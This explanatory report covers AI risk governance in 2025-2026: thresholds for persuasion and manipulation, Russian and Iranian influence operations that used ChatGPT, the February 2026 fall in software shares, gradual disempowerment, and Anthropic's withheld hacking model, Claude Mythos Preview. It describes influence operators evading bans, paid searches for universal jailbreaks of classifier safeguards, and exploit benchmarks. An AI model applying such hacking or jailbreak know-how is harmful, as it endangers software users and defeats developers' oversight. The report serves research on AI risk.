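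OpenAI has a good case on severity, given that definition. A stolen election doesn't kill anyone by itself. It could still pass the financial test, because the American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and a government that shrank it by 1% for one year would cost about $300 billion. But nobody could show that a chatbot had caused the loss. The definition also gives no weight to self-government, so a country whose voters had lost control of their politics peacefully and without a recession would not count as harmed.

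A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm. Persuasion has such paths. A false rumour could start a run on the banks, or persuasion could swing a narrow election to a leader who starts a war. These paths are long, and at every step other people could act differently. Indirectness alone can't disqualify a risk, though, because OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which doesn't injure anyone directly either. It does so because new abilities might arrive faster than the company could learn to oversee them.

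Of OpenAI's criteria, persuasion best meets the one on measurement, which calls for tests that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI's biology tests check whether a model can supply sensitive information about the stages of making a weapon, but they don't include the release of one. A persuasion experiment can directly measure whether people change their minds. Changing individual minds is still not the same as changing a country, and the petition experiments found that the chatbots best at changing opinions were not the best at getting signatures.

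An outcome is "net new" if it could not have been achieved at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with the tools of 2021. Whether persuasion by AI meets this test depends on who uses it. States ran online influence campaigns long before 2021, and it is unclear whether chatbots win votes more cheaply than advertisements do. But no one in 2021 could hold a separate conversation with each of a hundred million people every day, as the supplier of a popular assistant now can.

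The last criterion requires that the harm be felt at once or that no feasible remedy exist. Most persuasion doesn't meet it, because opinions drift back within months and opponents can answer. Persuasion does meet it when an opinion turns into a decision that is hard to reverse, such as an election result. The winner usually takes office and holds it for years, though courts occasionally annul elections, as Romania's did in December 2024 after reports of a covert online campaign.

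So persuasion is easy to measure, reasonably plausible and new in some forms, but weak on severity and speed. Because OpenAI requires all five, weak results on two are enough to exclude persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to this structure in general, because it covers only specific, named dangers that pass every test, and something outside that set might go wrong.

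The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "research categories", for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI has committed to keep developing threat models and tests for them. Its reason for moving nuclear weapons was that building one takes fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, so the company can't study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Nuclear risk is therefore severe enough but hard for a company to measure, which is nearly the reverse of persuasion. Leaving persuasion off even this list is the hardest part of the decision to defend, because listing it would have given the Safety Advisory Group periodic reviews of the evidence without making any release wait for a persuasion score.

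### Google DeepMind, the European code and Anthropic

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected. The company must then write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before general release. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues on Gemini 3 Pro produced the kind of evidence this process requires. However, the size of the effect depended on the topic, and there is no agreed number for "substantially", so the reviewers have a lot of discretion. Still, a company with such a threshold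 has to measure manipulation to know whether a model has crossed it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to analyse each of the four risks, judge the result against criteria it set in advance, reduce any unacceptable risk, and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed.

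That obliged OpenAI to address persuasion again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as a risk and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. The document sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after deployment may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for handling the most serious risks, so persuasion returned as a category for legal compliance. It is up to the AI Office to decide whether this satisfies the code.

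Anthropic's approach to persuasion has been closer to OpenAI's than to Google DeepMind's. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but set no threshold, explaining that the ability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic's usage rules forbid influence operations. Anthropic also signed the code, so it must assess manipulation before releasing a model in Europe.

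### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 give some idea of how well monitoring works. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented director named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and who did much of the published research themselves. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence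 campaigns* (2026), they used it mostly for reports to their own superiors.

Some of the fakes drew political responses. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group spread a recording in which a supposed official of the state water company said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* recounts that the Bolivian government had to deny it. In Peru, the operators posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a local outlet confirmed one such event, the Polish press reported it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

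OpenAI put the Dark Clark influence campaign in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which grades campaigns by how far their material spreads and who repeats it. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that this is the second-highest level, and that OpenAI had never before given it to a campaign it had disrupted. The scale does not measure whether the material changed anyone's mind. The operators' reports are poor evidence of whether the campaign persuaded people, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

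The Iranian operators relied on AI more heavily. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write emails pitching them to editors. Nearly 100 pieces appeared or reappeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, including one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives the ratings as Category 4 for the articles and Category 2 for the comments. The articles did better than the mass-produced comments because editors had accepted them, which gave them the outlets' credibility.

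Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write English authentic enough for those outlets. Fluent editing is a real gain for such an operation, but any good model can provide it. A persuasion threshold would probably not have caught this use. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns changes in people's beliefs as they interact with a model, and the readers of these articles never talked to one. A developer could have prevented the editing only by withholding a general writing tool from everyone, and the operators could still have used another company's model. OpenAI is right that monitoring suits campaigns of this kind better than a test before release.

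### What an account ban can stop

Monitoring worked here partly because the Russians typed their internal reports, including discussions of salaries and of whom to hire and fire, into a service that OpenAI runs. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, OpenAI would have seen none of this.

OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities. Exposure also led one site to take down pages, which a ban alone would not have done. Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists and removed their pages, Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT* reports. But another invented author's posts were still up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos when NPR published its report. The ban also came about 15 months after the first Iranian article that OpenAI identified.

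A ban also doesn't keep people out for good. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, and the operators got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. An earlier Russian campaign came back after OpenAI exposed it in 2024. OpenAI banned it again, and its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) noted that the group was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) described operators who used different models at different stages of their work. Such groups lose some time and a subscription when one supplier bans them.

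### Harm that arrives slowly

The campaigns provide evidence about only one kind of persuasion, in which outsiders break the rules and investigators can look for them. But if an assistant that millions of people consult daily leans politically, no user is breaking a rule, so there is no account to ban, and the supplier would have to investigate itself.

Critics of threshold policies argue that a threshold designed for sudden disasters may never be triggered by harm that accumulates in small amounts across a whole population, as the harm from air pollution does. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow harm counts only if it cannot be remedied. The legal definition in its 2026 document sets a much lower bar, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but its example is harm from a single incident, and years of slightly slanted answers would not include one.

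OpenAI's defenders can argue that slow harm need not hold up a release because it leaves time to respond. That is a fair reason to reserve hard thresholds for viruses and cyberattacks, but it depends on somebody noticing the harm, and the usual way of testing makes that difficult. If each update to an assistant moved its users' opinions 0.2 points further in one direction, an experiment with 10,000 people would probably miss the change, because it can detect only a difference of about 1 point between two versions. Detecting 0.2 points would take about 250,000 people, since the required number grows with the square of the precision. Each update would pass a comparison with the previous version, but after five updates the assistant would have moved opinion by 1 point.

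The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed old one, much as OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. If the baseline were the original version, the same 10,000 people would be enough to detect the drift by the fifth update.

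## The February 2026 fall in software shares, and economic dependence on AI

On 3 February 2026, software, financial services and asset management shares lost $285 billion in value, and Bloomberg Government reported that a new tool from Anthropic had set off the selling. The fall reflected a change in what investors expected, but it did not prove that an AI company could disrupt whole industries with one product. Most of the companies concerned went on to increase their sales.

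### The plug-ins and the selling

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that does office work for its user. A plug-in is a package of instructions and connections for one kind of job, and Anthropic released these without a new model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), the plug-ins automated tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The legal plug-in helped companies' own lawyers with contract reviews, briefings and standard replies.

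The heavy selling came on the following Tuesday and began with companies that sell legal information and data. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, fell nearly 18% at one point. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* puts the day's losses at 16% for Thomson Reuters, and 14% and 13% for its European rivals RELX and Wolters Kluwer. LegalZoom lost 19.7%, the financial data firm FactSet 10.5% and the advertising group Omnicom 11.2%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.84%.

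Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that 164 companies lost $611 billion in value over the whole week, even though prices recovered somewhat at the end. Singh and Ahmed put the S&P 500 software and services index's loss at about $1 trillion between 28 January and 5 February. These totals cover different companies and dates, so they can't be added together.

The plug-ins explain only part of the February fall. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) noted that a fund tracking American software shares had already fallen 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Alphabet and the chip designer Arm also unsettled investors that week with news about spending and sales. The best evidence that the plug-ins mattered is that legal publishers fell first, and by far more than the market. Anthropic's release probably explains the timing of the February fall and which shares fell first.

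Analysts gave several reasons for the selling. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders told Reuters that AI threatened per-user pricing. A company with 100 sales staff pays for 100 licences, but would need only 60 if AI let 60 people do the same work. Others expected customers to build their own programs with AI. In Ford and Reinicke (2026), *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, one analyst reasoned that Anthropic would move from law into sales, marketing and finance, and another said that the selling was prompting more selling. Ford and Reinicke also noted that neither ServiceNow nor Salesforce, two leading software makers, had told investors it was losing customers because of AI.

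Morningstar's analysts thought the reaction excessive, because the plug-in had nothing to do with legal research, the core of these publishers' legal businesses. According to their figures, RELX and Wolters Kluwer earned only 10% to 13% of their operating profit from legal work. If RELX had lost all of that profit, and investors valued profit from each of its businesses equally, its shares should have fallen by 13% at most. They fell by 14%, so investors either overreacted or also feared for RELX's scientific and risk businesses. Morningstar had a stake in the question, since it sells financial data and its own shares fell 9% that day.

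### What a fall in price can show

A share's price depends on what investors think the company's future profits are worth today. In the simplest model, the price equals next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect in payouts. For a hypothetical company that will pay $1 a share next year, the price is $25 if investors require a 9% annual return and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year forever. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.2%, the price falls to $20.83.

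1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $25.00  
1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.042) = $20.83

That is a fall of 17%, about as much as Thomson Reuters shares fell. A small change in a long-term forecast is enough to cause it, even though no customer has left and next year's payout is the same.

The effect of Anthropic's four-paragraph announcement was out of proportion to the effort, but it did not amount to leverage over the legal industry. Lawyers were still using Westlaw on Wednesday, and Anthropic could not control how far the shares fell or how long they stayed down. Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic wanted them to fall.

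Falling prices can themselves do harm by making it more expensive for a company to raise money or pay staff in shares. Ford and Reinicke reported that more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies had dropped to distressed prices within four weeks, meaning traders doubted the loans would be repaid in full. A developer that could move prices reliably would also know of each move in advance and could bet on it.

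Three weeks later, on 24 February, new announcements from Anthropic coincided with a rise in share prices. The company presented links between Claude Cowork and other companies' software, and showed how Thomson Reuters had used its tools to rebuild CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. LexisNexis, RELX's legal business, said it had built Anthropic's legal plug-in into its own product. Thomson Reuters gained 11% and RELX 5.5%, according to the Law Gazette. Anthropic's product news had now preceded large moves in both directions, which is closer to leverage over investors than the earlier fall alone.

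Staged release would probably not have prevented the fall. Investors respond to news of a product whether or not they can use it, so a trial at 50 law firms could have set off the same selling. Safety tests on new models would not have helped either, because the plug-ins did not introduce a new model.

### Revenues after February

The software index fell by more than 26% between late January and its low in April. By 6 October it had reached its highest level since November 2025 (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's profit growth for 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the episode a misguided panic. "SaaS" stands for "software as a service", which means renting out programs over the internet.

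The legal publishers grew too. Thomson Reuters' revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, and The Business Times' *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast* (2026) quotes an analyst who saw no sign that new AI companies were slowing the company down. RELX's underlying revenue rose 7% in the first nine months of the year, and 10% in its legal business, according to dpa-AFX's *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026). Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported growth of 6%.

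Keeping customers has cost money. Li and Soni (2026) reported in *Le chiffre d'affaires de Thomson Reuters progresse* that the profit margin of Thomson Reuters' legal division fell from 49% to 46.6%, partly because of spending on AI, and that the company's shares dropped 7% on the day it announced higher revenue.

The recovery has also been uneven. By late November, software shares in the S&P 500 were again slightly down for the year, according to Herbert's *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The security firm Palo Alto Networks had gained 89%, while Salesforce and Adobe had lost more than 30% and Intuit 58%. Salesforce's quarterly revenue was still growing by 13%, but its next forecast disappointed investors, according to CNA's *Salesforce shares slide on weaker-than-expected revenue forecast*.

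Intuit offers the clearest sign of business lost to AI. It owns the tax program TurboTax and Credit Karma, a website that recommends loans and credit cards. Late in 2026 it cut its revenue growth forecast from 9–10% to 8–9%, entirely because of Credit Karma. MarketBeat's *Intuit Cuts Revenue Outlook as Credit Karma Races to Catch Up* reports that its finance chief, Sandeep Aujla, blamed higher interest rates and consumers who now turn to AI for answers. PYMNTS's *Intuit CEO Says AI Tools Are New Front Doors for Discovery* (2026) quotes its chief executive describing AI tools as "new front doors for discovery". Intuit is now writing material for AI systems to find and show to their users, which it expects to take four to eight months.

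This is a different threat from the one investors had in mind in February. Credit Karma's customers had begun to take their questions to AI assistants, so it could lose business without anyone copying its product. The makers of those assistants gain some influence over which businesses people find, as Google did through its search rankings. The effect is small so far, since Credit Karma brings in about a tenth of Intuit's revenue and interest rates account for part of the shortfall.

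### Who would hold the leverage

When AI can replace a product, the product's customers gain first. A bank that could build its own sales software cheaply can demand a discount from Salesforce without building anything. The AI's maker gains leverage only if many banks actually build their own software and few rival models could do the work. That may take a while. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test for software firms could come in the second half of 2027, when there are more data centres to run AI that writes code.

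A firm that depends on an AI supplier gives that supplier leverage, and the more it would cost the firm to switch, the more leverage the supplier has. If moving to a rival model would cost a firm $3 million in rewritten software and retrained staff, its supplier can overcharge it by almost $3 million before switching would save the firm money. Thomson Reuters is fairly well protected. Its legal assistant, CoCounsel, has used models from OpenAI and other suppliers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*, and by November Thomson Reuters was also selling access to a model of its own. A small firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work has no fallback. Even a supplier with no wish to exploit its customers may stop serving them if it goes bankrupt or a government cuts it off, a danger that the Pentagon's dispute with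 Anthropic raised.

When many firms use the same model, they share its errors. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy applicant is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. If all five use one model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in 20. Each lender's error rate is 5% in both cases, so none would notice a difference in its own records. In practice, the chance for lenders using different models would lie somewhere between, since those models learn from similar data.

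Such an error gives nobody leverage until someone learns how to exploit it, as an attacker can with a flaw in widely used software. The maker can also cause such an error by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike then promised to send such updates to a small group of machines first. Staged release works well against this kind of harm, because the fault shows up quickly and the company can stop the update before most customers have it.

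AI agents that buy, sell or hire act for the customers who run them, so those customers normally hold the leverage. It passes to the maker if the model's habits determine which sellers or job applicants it favours. A slight preference for one airline, repeated across millions of bookings, could be worth more to that airline than an advertising campaign. The AI would hold leverage only if it pursued an aim that neither the customer nor the maker had given it. Agents and assistants already handle money. Aujla said that $1 billion in invoice payments had gone through AI in a month, though we can't tell from that figure how often the AI, and not a person, decided whom to pay.

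### Losing influence without an attacker

In all these cases some company or person ends up with the leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
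2. As AI does more of this work at lower cost, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. Organisations then need people less, and people can no longer get their way by threatening to withhold their work or their taxes.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend more on lobbying, and a state that lives on taxing them has less reason to listen to voters.
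5. By the time people object, they may be too weak to reverse the change.

States funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent. A government that can pay its army from oil sales depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments have been unresponsive to their citizens.

Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and the law protects them. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that votes and laws have lasted partly because governments needed the cooperation of the people who do a country's work. Nobody knows how well democracy would survive if governments no longer depended on workers, since no country has tried it.

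Amodei accepts part of the premise in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that AI may replace human thinking more generally than earlier technologies did, and that lasting job losses are a real possibility. His remedies include insurance against lower wages, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and, if necessary, a basic income paid for by taxes. The tax breaks would help keep workers needed. A basic income would replace their wages but not their bargaining power, and would leave them relying on the state. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. That power would not cover a model whose only danger was making people unnecessary.

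### Slow adoption and the figures for 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's full benefits to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and the law requires caution. They think people will spend more of their work instructing and supervising AI, and that companies will want to keep control because unreliable systems are bad for business.

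The figures for 2026 mostly support them on the speed of change. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in December. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, probably because someone still has to choose what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it. Investors who sold software shares in February were betting on much faster change.

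These figures are weaker evidence about control, because a firm can depend on AI without making any extra profit from it. If every accountant in a city uses the same assistant, competition pushes fees down and nobody's profit rises, but an accountant who gives it up can't match the others' prices. AI use also varies widely around the national average. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it, and these are close to the industries whose shares fell in February. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about incentives is also incomplete. A company has good reason to keep control of its own AI, but little reason to worry about what happens when every other company replaces its staff as well.

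Kulveit and colleagues set no date, so slow adoption doesn't refute their argument, but that also makes it hard to test. The argument would gain support if wages fell as a share of national income as AI use grew, and lose support if heavy users of AI kept hiring and changing suppliers freely. Holding back a model for a few months would make little difference to a process that takes years. Better evidence would help more. For example, the Census Bureau, which already asks businesses whether they use AI, could also ask how long they could keep operating if their supplier switched it off.

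## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld because of its hacking ability

The CrowdStrike crash of 2024 was an accident, but someone who finds a flaw in widely used software before its makers do could cause similar damage on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public, because it considered the model too good at finding and using such flaws. It first gave the model to a group of large organisations so that they could repair their software. Nine weeks later it released an equally capable model to everyone, with new safeguards.

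### One flaw, many industries

Banks, hospitals and power companies run largely the same operating systems, web browsers and libraries (ready-made code that programmers build into their own products). A vulnerability is a mistake in software that could let an outsider break in, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Until a program's makers learn of a vulnerability, they can't release a patch to fix it, and everyone who runs the program is exposed.

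When many organizations share the same software, an attack on it is cheap relative to the damage it can do. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find and exploit one flaw in a program that 10,000 hospitals use, or $5 per hospital. If every hospital had different software, attacking them all at the same price per flaw would cost $500 million. Defenders also benefit from shared software, because one patch can protect all 10,000 hospitals. But each hospital has to install the patch, and the attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

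On 21 October 2026, for example, the maintainers of PHP, a free programming language, announced two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP runs about 70% of websites, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug impacting wide swaths* (2026). Many operators shut their sites until they could install the patch, which disrupted government services in Britain, Finland and Japan. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) adds European hospitals and the economic data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis to the list of affected organisations, which had little in common except their use of PHP.

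Much of the disruption came from the precautions, and the attackers may have achieved little in the first days. The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reported that a security firm that tracks attackers saw no working attack tool a day after the announcement, though the head of the internet company Cloudflare knew of some apparent break-ins.

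A model like Mythos Preview supplies one condition for leverage, the ability to hack. Another condition, how well targets can resist, depends on how fast people find and repair security flaws. Anthropic planned to keep the ability from attackers for a while and use that time to strengthen resistance.

### The announcement of 7 April and the terms of access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. By the day of the announcement, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

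Anthropic gave restricted access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 named partners besides Anthropic were seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also had access. Participants could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products and in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

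Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic promised to report on the results within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous uses. It planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

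Only one of the named partners was a bank, so most banks had to judge the danger from outside the partnership. German banks consulted the authorities and security experts, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. The British government had its AI Security Institute test the model. On 2 June, the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI security that set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software flaws.

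### What the partners found and repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in about six weeks. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

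Progress on open-source software was slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Human experts, most of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If the same proportion held for the rest, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

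On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

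### Claude Fable 5 and what had changed in nine weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general release and Claude Mythos 5 only for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The two differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5 users' requests. If a request appears to involve hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is notified. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking safeguards.

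The main change since April was in the safeguards. The underlying ability was no less dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and charged less than half as much for it. The world's software was still unsafe too, because few of the reported open-source flaws had patches. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on safeguards. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a range of forbidden help, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days so that it could trace attacks spread over many requests.

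OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, so each further week of delay did less to keep such hacking ability from attackers than it would have in April.

The timing is still hard to explain. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, a week before the release, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still described them as something the company had "yet to develop". Yet Anthropic later said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so they must have existed in some form on 2 June. Perhaps the company was waiting for the last results. But it had not announced what result would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard or Anthropic had relaxed its standard.

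### Offline after three days

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given no details of its concern and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any company.

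A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, Fable 5's ability to do this added almost no risk. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

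The episode supports one objection to staged release, which is that a hosted service can be withdrawn almost as easily as restricted access. As soon as the order arrived, the company withdrew a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders, and the first of them regained access only after the government approved a set of American organisations on 26 June. Attackers using other models kept their access during those two weeks.

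### How large the jump in ability was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and these are separate skills. There is much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested exploiting on 898 real vulnerabilities that were already known. Each test ran as follows:

1. The AI agent received the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it.
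2. It had two hours to turn the flaw into an exploit.
3. The researchers had placed a secret string where the agent could reach it only by running code without permission. The agent had to hand in that string.
4. A second AI agent read the record and rejected any success that relied on a different flaw or another shortcut.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
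|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks, ten times as many as Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 solved 13%. The 17% and 13% figures somewhat understate the models' skill, because many of the flaws probably cannot lead to a full exploit. If 65% of the flaws can, which is the middle of the researchers' estimate, the two rates rise to 27% and 21%. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

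The researchers obtained these results with the models' safeguards and the target programs' standard defences switched off. When they turned the defences on, the success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. Real systems usually have such defences, so the 17% does not measure the share of real targets that the model could break into. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the paper's 16 authors, but the academic members designed the test.

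The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Quinn pointed out in the technology press that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

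The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 such tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some early comparisons that showed the two models level used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

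Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had begun to spend far more on the search. If a model finds one flaw for every $1,000 of computing, a company that raises its budget from $10,000 to $100,000 will find 100 flaws instead of 10 without any improvement in the model. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget and code. Mozilla's comparison with Opus 4.6 comes nearest to that, but the published figures do not include how much Mozilla spent each time.

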